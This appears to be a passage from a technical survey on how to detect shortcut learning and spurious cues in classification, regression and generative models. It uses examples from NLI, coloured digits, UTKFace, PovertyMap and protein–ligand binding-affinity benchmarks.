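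Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that the model had learned to use the premise. That is fair in general, with one clear exception. The model was right on only 42% of the examples whose label changed from "neither" to "true", so it may still have relied on the hypothesis in some of them.

Two models can also differ on the same benchmark. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied a task in which a language model reads the log of an AI agent's work and must find the step where the agent went wrong. This should involve comparing steps with each other, yet a simple classifier that scored each step separately found the faulty one in all 311 logs from one agent. The logs also contained a second cue. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step because of how the benchmark's creators had inserted the errors.

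Xu and Gao moved this second cue by adding plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 lost 4 percentage points of accuracy and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, while models that Xu and Gao had trained on the benchmark's own labels lost between 31 and 99. The added text itself could explain only about 9 of those points, because a classifier that could not see where the reasoning stopped lost about that many. The trained models, which depended on the cue, had the best scores before the edit, at least 99.7% compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1.

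A benchmark can have a low partial-input score and still contain shortcuts. Feng and colleagues show this with an artificial dataset in which every premise and every hypothesis contains a code word. When the premise contains A, the label is "true" if the hypothesis contains B, "false" if it contains F and "neither" if it contains D. Each code word is useless on its own, so both partial-input baselines do no better than chance, but a model that sees both words can answer perfectly without understanding either sentence.

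They found a milder version of this in real data. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1% on SNLI, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%. With that extra word, the model solved 15% of the examples that had seemed free of the shortcut.

### The planted cue

An evaluator who can train models can also choose the cue and decide how closely it goes with the target. This takes an editable training set and enough computing power to train several models. The procedure is:

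1. Choose a cue and several strengths for its correlation with the target, including zero.
2. Make a training set of the same size for each strength.
3. Train the same kind of model on each set.
4. Test every model on cases in which the cue is uninformative or points to a wrong answer.

The zero-strength version shows how hard the task is without a shortcut. *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) includes one. Its software draws handwritten digits and controls six properties, including shape, colour and size. Each training set has 43,740 images, whether two properties are independent, always go together, or go together with some exceptions. An evaluator can therefore compare models whose training sets differ only in the correlation.

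It is also possible to plant several cues at once and see which one a model prefers. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on images in which all the cues agreed with the label. If every training image of class 1 was small, of class 2 triangular and of class 3 blue, and each of these properties occurred in no other class, a small blue triangle would reveal which property a network used. An answer of 1 would point to size, 2 to shape and 3 to colour. For K cues with L values each, the score for cue k is

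acc_k = (1/L^K) Σ P(f(X) = value of cue k in X),

where the sum runs over all combinations of cue values. A network that used only cue k would score 1 for that cue and 1/L for each of the others.

All three kinds of network that Scimeca and colleagues tested scored close to 1 for colour on simple coloured shapes. On photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender or age. But no combination of these three cues fully explained the networks' perfect accuracy on images where the cues agreed, so the researchers suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue.

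The harm a cue does depends on more than how often it accompanies a label. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) used an image generator to make pictures of four dog breeds on six kinds of background. In one part of the training data, 97% of each breed's pictures had that breed's usual background, and in the other part 87% did. The test pictures showed each breed on a background it had never appeared on in training. With the same training percentages, the same network scored 72%, 70% or 66% accuracy, depending on which backgrounds went with which breeds. The paper offers no theoretical explanation for the difference.

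A positive result therefore shows that a given training method is susceptible to a given cue at a given strength. It cannot show that a deployed model relies on that cue, because the correlation may be weaker or absent in that model's training data. Eulig and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their suite does not directly prove how well a model would generalise to real-world data.

### Scores for outputs that are not labels

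In regression, a large error in conflicting cases could have many causes. A more specific score is the pull toward the cue:

pull = (truth − prediction) / (truth − value the cue suggests)

The value that the cue suggests is the best guess from the cue alone, such as the median target among the training examples with that cue. Suppose a digit's true rotation is 70°, its background colour suggests 30°, and the model estimates 58°. The pull is (70 − 58)/(70 − 30) = 0.3, so the estimate has moved 30% of the way from the true value to the one the cue suggests. A pull of 0 means no movement, 1 means the model gives the cue's value, and a negative number means the estimate has moved away from the cue's value.

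The score becomes unstable when the truth and the cue's value are close together. If they were 32° and 30°, an ordinary error of 3° would give a pull of 1.5 or −1.5. An evaluator can leave such cases out or fit a single pull to all cases by least squares:

Σ (truth − prediction)(truth − cue value) / Σ (truth − cue value)²

This gives cases more weight the further the cue's value is from the truth.

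A model that ignores the cue can still have a positive pull. Many models underestimate high values, which looks the same as a pull towards the cue when the cue suggests a low value. A paired edit separates the two effects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the evaluator puts the same digit on a colour that suggests 110°, and the estimate rises from 58° to 74°. The average of the two estimates is 66°, so the model is 4° too low regardless of colour, and each colour moves the estimate another 8° towards the value it suggests. The pull due to colour is therefore (74 − 58)/(110 − 30) = 0.2 rather than 0.3.

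A low pull does not rule out dependence on the cue either. When Xu and Gao moved the point where the agent's reasoning stopped, the specially trained models lost up to 99 points of accuracy, but at most 8.4% of the answers that had matched the cue moved to its new position. Most of the rest landed on other wrong positions. A regression model could also make large errors in all directions when a cue is out of place, and these would average to a pull near zero. Evaluators should therefore report the MAE for aligned and conflicting cases alongside the pull.

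For object detection, the basic score is the share of objects that the detector finds at a fixed confidence threshold. In another invented example, a detector finds 90% of a set of objects in the original photographs, 84% when they are pasted into another typical scene and 70% when they are pasted into an untypical one. The typical scene is the control edit, so the first drop of 6 points is due to editing and the further drop of 14 points is due to context. Without the control, all 20 points would have been attributed to context.

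Because the same objects appear in every version, the evaluator can also count how many the detector lost and how many it gained. A net loss of 14 points could mean it lost 14% of the objects and gained none, or lost 24% and gained 10%. The second pattern would suggest that the detector is sensitive to other changes in the image, not only to whether the scene is typical. False positives need a separate count because the share of objects found does not include them.

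For a generator, the score is how often a requested attribute is missing from the output for conflicting prompts, minus how often it is missing for aligned ones. Suppose that an evaluator generates 200 pictures for each of four prompts and checks whether the requested background is there. The numbers are invented:

| Prompt | Type | Background missing |
|---|---|---|
| A gull by a lake | Aligned | 4% |
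| A woodpecker in a forest | Aligned | 6% |
| A gull in a forest | Conflicting | 26% |
| A woodpecker by a lake | Conflicting | 14% |

The average is 20% for the conflicting prompts and 5% for the aligned ones, so the score is 15 points. The two gull prompts alone would have given 22 points, but part of that could be a general difficulty with forests. Using all four prompts largely cancels out such a difficulty, because each bird and each background occurs once in an aligned prompt and once in a conflicting one.

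Here too, the evaluator should count outputs that follow the cue (a gull by a lake) separately from other failures (a gull against a plain grey background). The same score works for text, where it could be the share of summaries that omit a fact the user asked for.

### Choosing a construction

The choice of test depends mainly on whether the evaluator knows the cue, has access to the training data and can edit the inputs. If the evaluator knows the cue and can edit the inputs, a paired edit is usually best, because it compares the model's outputs on two versions of the same case. If the evaluator can't edit the inputs, they have to find existing cases to build a balanced test set. When the training data are closed, similar public data may at least indicate which cells are aligned.

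If the cue is unknown, the evaluator can test the model with a contrast set, which doesn't require identifying the cue. A partial-input baseline can narrow down where the cue is, and the evaluator can then test the model itself with a paired edit or a balanced test set. If the original training data are closed, the evaluator can often train the baseline on one part of the benchmark and test it on another, as Xu and Gao did. Using a planted cue requires training models, and it suits questions about a training method better than questions about a finished model.

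| Cue | Training data | Inputs editable? | Suitable construction | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Open | Yes | Paired edit with a control edit; planted cue to test the training method | Reliance on other cues |
| Known | Open | No | Balanced test set | Whether the cue or a lack of data causes the errors |
| Known | Closed | Yes | Paired edit with a control edit | How the model came to rely on the cue |
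| Known | Closed | No | Balanced test set, with aligned cells estimated from similar data | Which cells were rare in training |
| Unknown | Open | Yes | Contrast set for the model; partial-input baseline to look for the cue | Which cue caused a failure, until a paired edit tests it |
| Unknown | Open | No | Partial-input baseline, then a balanced test set for any cue it reveals | Cues that need several parts of the input |
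| Unknown | Closed | Yes | Contrast set | Which cue caused a failure |
| Unknown | Closed | No | Partial-input baseline trained on part of the benchmark | Whether the model uses the shortcut at all |

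## Regression: testing every combination of cue and target value

Xu and colleagues applied the balanced test set to regression and called the problem Deep Spurious Regression. In their training data, some combinations of cue and target value are common, some are rare and some never occur.

### The same cue in classification and regression

To see how a continuous target changes the effect of a cue, Xu and colleagues made two tasks from handwritten digits on red, blue or green backgrounds. One was to name the digit, from 1 to 9, and the other was to estimate the rotation of a "2". During training, each colour appeared mostly with one part of the target range, in the same proportions for both tasks. Both test sets were balanced.

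The classifier mostly failed outside a colour's usual range, while the regression error grew gradually with the distance from that range. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of the targets. A classifier treats digits as unrelated classes, so training on many red 3s helps it no more with a red 4 than with a red 9. In the regression task, a "2" at 50 degrees looks much like a "2" at 45 degrees, so training on one helps with the other.

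Conflicting cases in regression differ a lot in difficulty. A digit rotated one degree outside the usual range for its colour counts as conflicting but is barely harder than one just inside it. The average error over all conflicting cases depends on how far outside the range they lie, so a plot of error against that distance is more informative.

### From a continuous target to cells

Each cell combines a bin k of target values with a cue value a. Xu and colleagues count the training examples in each cell, n(k, a), and sort the cells into four groups by this number. They then report the average error in each group and the error in its worst cell:

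- Full cells have more than 100 training examples.
- Medium cells have 20 to 100.
- Sparse cells have fewer than 20.
- Empty cells have none, although the test set contains examples of them.

Waterbirds has no empty cells, meaning combinations of cue and target value with no training examples. In an empty cell, the model has to combine what it learned about the target from other cue values with what it learned about this cue value from other target values.

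### The four benchmarks

| Dataset | Target | Cue | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Age, 1 to 116 years | Ethnic group (5) | 17,620 | 3,730 |
| SkyFinder | Temperature, −27.2 to 50.0 °C | Camera (47) | 64,945 | 6,766 |
| PovertyMap | Poverty index, −1.1 to 2.5 | Country (20) | 6,034 | 545 |
| CodeNet | Run time, 0 to 1,000 ms | Programming language (13) | 19,500 | 6,374 |

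The three image datasets are uneven because their sources are. For example, one SkyFinder camera supplied 3,464 training images and another only 14. For CodeNet, Xu and colleagues created the unevenness by choosing 1,500 programs in each language so that the run times followed a bell curve, which leaves few examples in the tails. The test set has about the same number of programs in each 50 ms bin.

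They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the photographs and satellite images. For CodeNet, they started from a language model that already predicted properties of programs and retrained only the part that produces its output.

### What the errors show

With ordinary training, the MAE rose on every benchmark as the cells became emptier:

| | Overall | Full | Medium | Sparse | Empty | Worst cell |
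|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace (years) | 7.39 | 4.34 | 6.24 | 7.19 | 9.83 | 73.56 (empty) |
| SkyFinder (°C) | 3.68 | 2.27 | 2.94 | 4.49 | 5.22 | 29.78 (empty) |
| PovertyMap (index) | 0.504 | 0.256 | 0.335 | 0.494 | 0.744 | 2.452 (sparse) |
| CodeNet (ms) | 268.7 | 165.4 | 268.8 | 529.8 | none | 711.3 (sparse) |

Comparing cue values without dividing the target range would have hidden most of this. In UTKFace, the highest MAE for any ethnic group was 9.19 years, not much above the overall 7.39.

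It is less clear how much of the pattern comes from the cue, because sparse and empty cells probably often have unusual target values, such as very old age or extreme cold. A model may do badly on those values whatever the cue.

The experiment with four background colours from the first section avoids this problem. Each colour had 450 training images in its own 45-degree range and 50 in each of the other three, so every range had 600 images and no angle was rare. The MAE was 7.5 degrees in full cells, 20.2 in medium ones, 15.3 in sparse ones and 13.5 in empty ones, so error did not rise steadily as the cells became emptier. Xu and colleagues also note that some sparse ranges remained easy while models failed badly in others. The number of training examples in a cell is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the cue misleads the model there.

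A "2" turned upside down still looks rather like a "2", so a network could confuse angles near 0 with angles near 180 even if it ignores colour. Some of the largest errors in this controlled test may come from this confusion.

The CodeNet test run times are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 ms, so always answering 500 ms would give an MAE of about 250 ms. The trained model did worse, at 268.7 ms. In sparse cells its average error was 529.8 ms, which is more than the constant answer's maximum error of 500 ms, so its estimates for these programs must often have been near the wrong end of the range. Reliance on the programming language would explain this, but so would a general tendency to predict the run times that were most common in training. Measuring the pull toward the cue separately for each language would help to tell the two apart.

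### Thin cells and the choice of bins

The most striking number, 73.56 years, probably comes from one photograph. Besides the MAE, Xu and colleagues report the geometric mean of the errors,

GM = (|e₁| · |e₂| · … · |eₙ|)^(1/n),

where each e is the difference between a prediction and the truth. The geometric mean is always below the ordinary mean unless all the errors have the same size. In the worst empty cell of UTKFace, both means are 73.56, which is what a cell with a single test image would give. The two also agree in the worst empty cell of SkyFinder, at 29.78 °C. On PovertyMap they agree, to the precision reported, in the worst cell of all four groups.

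An error of 73.56 years on a single photograph shows that the network can fail badly. It is weak evidence about how the network performs on a combination of age and ethnicity, because the photograph may have a wrong age label or show an unusual face.

Cells with so few images are hard to avoid. PovertyMap has 545 test images for 20 countries, or about 27 per country. Xu and colleagues do not say how many bins they used for it, but even with ten, the average cell would have fewer than three test images. SkyFinder has more data but also more cameras. With bins one degree wide, it would have about 3,600 cells, with fewer than two test images per cell on average.

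Wider bins hold more images but give a less detailed result. They can also move a photograph from a sparse cell to a medium one, even though the model and the photograph stay the same. Suppose a dataset has five training photographs for each year of age between 70 and 79 in one ethnic group. With one-year bins, a test photograph of a 75-year-old belongs to a sparse cell with five examples. With a ten-year bin, it belongs to a medium cell with 50.

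When Xu and colleagues trained on half of the UTKFace images, the overall MAE rose from 7.39 to 8.13 years, but the MAE in full cells (those with over 100 training images) fell from 4.34 to 2.83. This is probably because fewer cells were still full, and the remaining ones were easier. Halving the width of the bins would also roughly halve the number of images in each cell, so it could produce the same false improvement without any change to the model.

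A tester can limit these problems with a few precautions:

- Choose the bin width before seeing any results, based on the smallest difference in the target that matters to users.
- Merge neighbouring bins until every cell has a reasonable number of test cases, such as 20.
- State how many test cases lie behind each worst-cell score.
- Repeat the analysis with bins half as wide and twice as wide, and report any conclusion that changes.

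The test also needs a label for the cue in every example. The camera or programming language is recorded with the data, but ethnic group in UTKFace is a judgement with five categories, including "Others". Xu and colleagues warn that incomplete or noisy labels can give a false sense of robustness.

### Two smoothing methods and their results

Xu and colleagues also propose two training methods that give more weight to examples from rare combinations. Their methods smooth the cell counts in two directions before computing the weights, because weighting each example by the inverse of its cell's raw count lets a few images dominate training.

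Within each cue value, neighbouring target values share their counts, so an age of 71 is not treated as rare if there are many photographs of people aged 70 and 72. Similar cue values then share counts as well:

ñ(k, a) = Σ K(a, a′) · n(k, a′),

where the sum runs over all cue values a′, and K(a, a′) is larger the more similar a and a′ are. For example, if one camera has no images at −10 °C but another in a similar climate has many, the smoothed count for the first camera is no longer zero. The final weight of an example falls as both smoothed counts rise.

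Label-MDS and Feature-MDS both use multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places items on a map so that similar ones lie close together, but they measure similarity differently. Label-MDS compares the distributions of target values, so two cameras are similar if they recorded similar temperatures. Feature-MDS compares the network's average internal representation of the images from each camera, and updates the comparison during training.

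The table compares their overall MAE with that of ordinary training and two strong alternatives. Rank-N-Contrast trains a network to order its internal representations by target value. Square-root reweighting weights each example by one over the square root of a count, without smoothing.

| | Ordinary training | Label-MDS | Feature-MDS | Rank-N-Contrast | Square-root reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
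| UTKFace | 7.39 | 7.30 | 7.22 | 7.38 | 7.31 |
| SkyFinder | 3.68 | 3.54 | 3.56 | 3.49 | 3.53 |
| PovertyMap | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.488 | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| CodeNet | 268.7 | 243.4 | 250.5 | not tested | 248.2 |
| Average rank | 6.41 | 3.55 | 3.68 | 4.70 | 4.63 |

The average rank covers every score Xu and colleagues report, including those for each group of cells. Their two methods come first and second, well ahead of ordinary training. Their combined ranking omits square-root reweighting, but its ranks on the four datasets average 4.63, which would put it third. On SkyFinder, Rank-N-Contrast ranks first and has a lower overall MAE than either of their methods.

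The gains are largest where data are scarce. In the sparse cells of CodeNet, Feature-MDS reduced the MAE from 529.8 to 429.0 ms, and using both methods together reduced it to 413.5 ms. However, Feature-MDS raised the MAE in the full cells from 165.4 to 196.0 ms. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this kind of trade-off.

Some of the smaller gains may come from tuning. Xu and colleagues tried Feature-MDS with twelve settings on UTKFace, and the test MAE ranged from 7.22 to 7.46 years. Their main results report the best of the twelve scores, and six of the settings did worse than ordinary training. The improvement on CodeNet is much larger and more convincing.

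They also removed some age ranges from the UTKFace training data to compare two kinds of empty cell. With ordinary training, the MAE was 10.1 years for ages that still had data, 13.5 for gaps between them, and 25.7 for ages beyond either end. Feature-MDS reduced the MAE to 12.0 in the gaps and 20.9 beyond the ends. An average over all empty cells combines the two kinds, so they are worth reporting separately.

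### The earlier PovertyMap test: new countries

The satellite images in PovertyMap come from an older benchmark, *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which assembled ten datasets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. The *WILDS* version of PovertyMap has 19,669 images of villages in 23 African countries. The target is an index of household assets from surveys. These surveys are expensive, and most African countries go at least four years between them, so a model that works in a country without survey data would be useful.

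Koh and colleagues therefore kept whole countries out of training. They used 13 or 14 countries for training, four or five others for choosing between models, and another four or five for the final test. Because the dataset is small, they repeated this with five divisions of the countries. They also set aside about 1,000 test images from the training countries, so that a tester can compare the error in those countries with the error in new ones.

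They give roofs as an example. In Kenya and Uganda, researchers have used metal roofs as a sign of wealthier households and thatched roofs as a sign of poorer ones. In another country metal roofs might indicate poverty, and a model that had learned to associate them with wealth would make systematic errors there.

An agency expanding into new countries needs the older PovertyMap test, while one looking for poor districts in countries it already covers needs the newer test.

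The choice of score also affects which errors a test can detect. *PGrad* (2023), a later study of training methods, trained on 13 countries, tested on 5, and scored the estimates by their Pearson correlation with the true values. This correlation is 1 whenever the estimates and the true values lie on a rising straight line, so a model that put every village in a country 0.5 too high could still have a perfect correlation within that country. The MAE would detect this error, which would be expected if the model gave an unfamiliar country the average of a similar-looking one.

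Koh and colleagues also used a control that would help when some target values are rare. In another of their datasets, a network learns to classify land use from older satellite images and is tested on newer ones. To find out whether the newer images were simply harder, they replaced half of the training images with newer ones. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, so much of the original loss came from the change over time rather than the difficulty of the images. In regression, a tester with spare examples of a rare cell could similarly move some of them into the training set and measure how much the error falls.

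### A measure of the shortcut, and why tuning can increase it

The benchmarks show that errors are larger for unusual combinations, but they give no direct measure of how much a model has learned from the cue. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, define one and analyse it mathematically. They split each input into a core feature x, which determines the target g apart from random noise, and a cue c, which is correlated with x but adds nothing once x is known. For a model f, the measure is

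C = Cov(f(x̃, c), g),

where Cov is the covariance and x̃ is a core feature from an unrelated example. In their illustration, x is a boat, c is the blue water behind it, and x̃ is a truck. If the model's output for a truck on blue water still varies with the label of the original boat picture, the background must be responsible.

The coloured digits show how a tester could estimate C:

1. Take a test image from data with the original link between colour and angle, and record its colour and its angle g.
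2. Put a randomly chosen digit from another image on that colour.
3. Record the model's estimate for the new image.
4. Repeat for many images and compute the covariance between the estimates and the recorded angles.

A model that ignores colour has C = 0, but so could a model that uses colour in a way that happens not to vary with the target. The measure also requires inputs that the tester can take apart and recombine.

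C also sets a limit on how well the model can do when the cue stops being informative. If the outputs and the targets both have mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error on independently combined features is at least

2 − 2√(1 − C²).

For example, with C = 0.6 that is 0.4, while always guessing the mean would give 1. A model with a high C therefore cannot do well on a balanced test set, even if its ordinary score is good.

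Bombari and Mondelli then calculate C for ridge regression. This is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and it minimises

(1/n) Σ (prediction − target)² + λ · (sum of squared weights).

A larger λ means stronger regularisation, which usually helps when data are noisy or limited. In linear regression without a penalty, and with more examples than features, C is zero on average. Any reliance on the cue then comes from random noise, because the cue adds no information beyond the core feature.

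The penalty changes this because two moderate weights cost less than one large one, so the model shifts some of the weight from the core feature to the cue. In the simplest case, with a single core feature and a single cue, both of variance 1 and with correlation ρ, the formula of Bombari and Mondelli reduces to

C = ρ²τ / ((1 + τ)² − ρ²),

where τ is the effective strength of the penalty and equals λ when data are unlimited. For ρ = 0.8, C is 0 without a penalty, 0.11 at τ = 0.1 and 0.20 at τ = 0.6, its highest value. At that point the model gives the core feature a weight of 0.5 and the cue a weight of 0.25, although the correct weights are 1 and 0. With a very strong penalty all the weights shrink towards zero, and C falls to 0.05 at τ = 10.

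As the penalty λ increases from zero, the ordinary test error first falls and later rises. A developer would normally choose the λ with the lowest ordinary test error. Bombari and Mondelli's main result is a proof that this λ lies in the range where C is positive and still increasing. The proof assumes normally distributed data, a linear relationship, core features that are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance, and many more examples than features.

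So a developer who tunes a model on ordinary validation data will choose one that has learned the spurious correlation, because the cue helps on such data. The result also suggests that a slightly weaker penalty should reduce C while barely raising ordinary error, which changes very little near its minimum. Testers who compare training methods should tune each one in the same way, since the penalty alone can change how much a model relies on the cue.

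Regularisation does not always have this effect. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) also analyses linear regression, but for cues that occur in only a few training examples. It identifies two ranges of conditions in which the same kind of penalty reduces reliance on the cue and improves accuracy. A developer therefore has to measure the effect for the specific cue.

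Another result connects the theory to larger models. It concerns simple cues, which vary in only a few consistent ways, like a plain blue background. Bombari and Mondelli processed the backgrounds in photographs of boats and trucks to make them less simple in this sense. As the backgrounds became harder to learn, C fell and the ordinary test error rose.

The second result concerns models with far more parameters than training examples. Bombari and Mondelli studied a network with a very wide layer of fixed random weights followed by a trained final layer. They proved that its predictions approach those of ridge regression with a positive penalty, even if the developer sets no penalty. Such a network can therefore learn the spurious correlation where plain linear regression would not. In their experiments, a small network with two trained layers also had a clearly positive C with almost no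 penalty. The proof does not cover such two-layer networks or the much deeper ones that Xu and colleagues trained.

### When the cue is a number too

All four benchmarks use categorical cues, but many cues are continuous, such as the brightness of a photograph or the length of a text. A tester could divide both the target and the cue into bins, but 20 bins for each would produce 400 cells, and the problem of having too few examples per cell would return and be worse.

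Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, avoid bins altogether. Their goal is the condition given earlier for targets that cause the input, such as age: among cases with the same true target, the model's output should not vary with the cue. Checking this directly requires many cases with the same target, and a continuous target may never take exactly the same value twice. Their measure, CIRCE, works around this in three steps:

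1. Predict the cue from the target, for example brightness from age.
2. Subtract the prediction, which leaves the part of the cue that the target does not explain.
3. Measure whether the model's internal features still vary with that remainder.

In symbols,

CIRCE = ‖Cov(φ(X), ψ(Z, Y) − E[ψ(Z, Y) | Y])‖²,

where X is the input, Y the target, Z the cue and φ(X) the model's features. The function ψ turns the cue and the target into a large set of curved functions of both, so that the measure also responds to relationships that are not straight lines. If the functions are rich enough, CIRCE is zero exactly when the condition holds.

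Pogodin and colleagues added CIRCE to the training loss as a penalty and tested this on images of simple shapes. The target was a shape's vertical position and the cue was its horizontal position. The two positions were linked in the training images, where random vertical shifts made the horizontal position the more precise predictor of the recorded target. They were unrelated in the test images. When the training link was a straight line, CIRCE did about as well as an older method that uses only simple differences between the cue and its predicted value. The older method did poorly when the link was curved, and CIRCE did best.

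They also trained a network to estimate the camera angle in photographs of 28 people's faces, with the direction of the light as the cue. On this task, CIRCE did only slightly better than the next best method. In both image experiments, the researchers created the link between cue and target by choosing which images to use, so the results don't show how common or harmful such shortcuts are in naturally collected data.

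CIRCE also lacks a threshold for testing a finished model. On a limited sample, its value is rarely exactly zero even for a sound model, and Pogodin and colleagues left open how large it must be to count as evidence of dependence. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) examines such tests and identifies the first step, predicting one variable from another, as the main difficulty. If that prediction is poor, the remainder after subtracting it still contains information about the target, and a sound model can appear to depend on the cue.

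A tester who can set the cue directly can extend the paired edit to a continuous cue. Pogodin and colleagues did this on artificial data. For each case, they gave the cue many different values and computed the variance of the model's outputs. This variance, averaged over all cases, is zero for a model that ignores the cue. In one experiment, a network with ordinary training had an average variance of 0.18, and CIRCE reduced this to less than a millionth. The mean squared error on ordinary test data rose from 0.0002 to 0.197, on a target with variance 1, because the cue had made the target very easy to predict on that data.

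## Regression: models that score well from the wrong part of the input

The tests in the previous section start with a cue that someone has already named, such as a camera or a country. A partial-input baseline can expose a shortcut before anyone has named the cue, because it only requires leaving out a part of the input that the task should depend on. Researchers have tried this on three tasks whose output is one or a few numbers: predicting how tightly a drug molecule binds to a protein, where a self-driving car should go in the next three seconds, and how good a language model's answer is. In all three, models scored competitively using only a small part of the input.

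### Binding affinity from half of the pair

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and chemists want to know how tightly a molecule will bind before they make it. They express the strength as pK = −log₁₀ K, where K is a concentration that is lower for tighter binding. A difference of 1 in pK is therefore a tenfold difference in strength. A model that predicts pK receives a three-dimensional structure of the molecule in a pocket of the protein. Neither the molecule nor the protein should be enough on its own to predict pK, because a molecule can bind tightly to one protein and hardly at all to another.

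Researchers usually train these models on PDBbind, a database of about 19,000 such structures with measured affinities, and test them on CASF-2016, which has 57 proteins with five molecules each. Durant, Boyles and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly interrogating machine learning-based scoring functions*, trained three baselines on the same data. One received only chemical properties of the molecule, another only a count of each type of amino acid around the pocket. The third received both lists, but nothing about how the two partners fit together. The table gives the correlation between estimates and measurements on CASF-2016 and on two alternative test sets:

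| Model | CASF-2016 | Structures from 2019 or later | Same molecules, different proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule only | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Protein only | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Both, without 3D structure | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Five published models | 0.74 to 0.82 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.17 to 0.35 |
| Smina, a classical formula | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

On CASF-2016, the baseline that used no 3D structure matched or beat every published model that used it. The protein-only score of 0.75 is especially misleading. A protein-only model gives nearly the same estimate for every molecule in a given pocket, so it can't help a chemist choose between candidate drugs.

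These scores are possible because many of the proteins and molecules in the test pairs also appear in the training data, though in different pairs. *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions* reports this overlap for all the proteins in the test set and a third of the molecules.

Durant and colleagues also tested whether the published models take the same shortcut. They placed each molecule in a randomly chosen protein from a different family. The models' estimates still correlated with the affinity for the original protein, which means they depended partly on recognising the molecule. The researchers also pushed molecules up to 10 ångströms into the body of the protein, where the atoms would overlap. Most models became only gradually less accurate. One model that was strongly affected, PointVS, had first been trained to predict whether a molecule's position was plausible.

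### Repairing the split

The two right-hand columns of the table show attempts at a better test set. Splitting by date changed little, since new structures often involve familiar proteins. The best published model scored 0.70, and the baseline without 3D structure scored 0.67.

For the last column, Durant and colleagues selected 365 structures in which the same molecules occur with different proteins and have very different affinities. Recognising the molecule is then almost useless, and the molecule-only score fell to 0.08. But the protein-only baseline now scored highest. About 88% of the test pockets came from protein families that were also in the training data, so the selection had weakened the molecule cue but left the protein cue in place.

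In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) repaired the training data instead. They compared structures by the shape of the protein, the chemistry of the molecule and its position in the pocket. For 49% of the CASF test structures, they found a training structure that was similar in all three respects and had a pK within 1 unit. A program that averaged the pK of the five most similar training structures reached a correlation of 0.716.

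Their repaired training set, PDBbind CleanSplit, leaves out the data that closely resembles a test structure, about 4% of the total. It also thins out groups of near-identical training structures, which removes another 7.8%. The next table shows the root-mean-square error on CASF-2016 before and after the repair. This metric resembles the MAE but gives more weight to large errors. Graber and colleagues designed one of the models, GEMS, and retrained an older one, Pafnucy.

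| Method | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five most similar structures | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Average of five most similar molecules | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |

Pafnucy fell from the best score to barely ahead of the lookup methods, while GEMS lost little. Without the protein, GEMS still beats both lookup methods after the repair, and adding the protein reduces its error by only 17%. These results support a weaker conclusion than that of Graber and colleagues, who describe the estimates without the protein as very inaccurate and conclude that the full model must understand how the protein and molecule interact.

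The 144 test structures that had no close match in PDBbind to begin with provide better evidence for the repair. On these, GEMS had an error of 1.483 after training on all of PDBbind and 1.367 after training on CleanSplit, which is smaller. The near-duplicates had apparently been teaching the model to match structures rather than learn something more general.

The filter removes a look-alike only if its pK is close to that of the test structure, because Graber and colleagues wanted to keep examples where a small chemical change has a large effect. The remaining look-alikes therefore all differ from the test structure by more than a factor of ten in strength. These mislead a model that matches structures, so the rise in its error after filtering may exaggerate how much it had gained from matching.

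CleanSplit also leaves the test complexes' more distant relatives in the training data. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), on which Graber also worked, removed whole clusters of similar pockets, one at a time, and tested on the missing cluster. After training on CleanSplit, GEMS had a correlation of 0.815 on CASF-2016, but it averaged only 0.470 over seven unseen clusters, with a range from 0.236 to 0.717. Some of this drop is probably due to the narrower range of proteins in each cluster. CASF-2016 covers many kinds of protein, so part of a model's correlation there comes from predicting which proteins tend to bind tightly. Within one cluster, the model mostly has to rank molecules, which is harder even when the protein is familiar from training.

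Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026), in *MIRAGE*, grouped proteins by familiarity, measured as the number of PDBbind structures in the same family, and calculated the correlation in each group. They included only true pK values from 4.5 to 8.0 because a wider range makes a high correlation easier to reach. Nesso-1 and Boltz-2 are recent models that predict affinity from the protein's sequence and the molecule. The random forest is a much simpler model, which they tested on families left out of its training data.

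| Structures in the family | 1 | 2–5 | 6–20 | 21–80 | 81–300 | Over 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesso-1 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Boltz-2 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Random forest | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Across all proteins, Nesso-1 beats the forest, 0.588 to 0.479, but for families with at most five structures, the forest wins, 0.411 to 0.324. Someone starting work on a little-studied protein would therefore choose the wrong model if they relied on the overall score. The Boltz-2 results are less certain because they come from only 583 structures.

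Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues acknowledge that the number of structures in a public database is only a proxy for what a model was trained on. If well-studied families were easier for some other reason, the forest should have done better on them too, but it didn't. The researchers also ran a protein-only baseline, which reached a correlation of 0.637 on a random split and 0.248 when they held out whole families.

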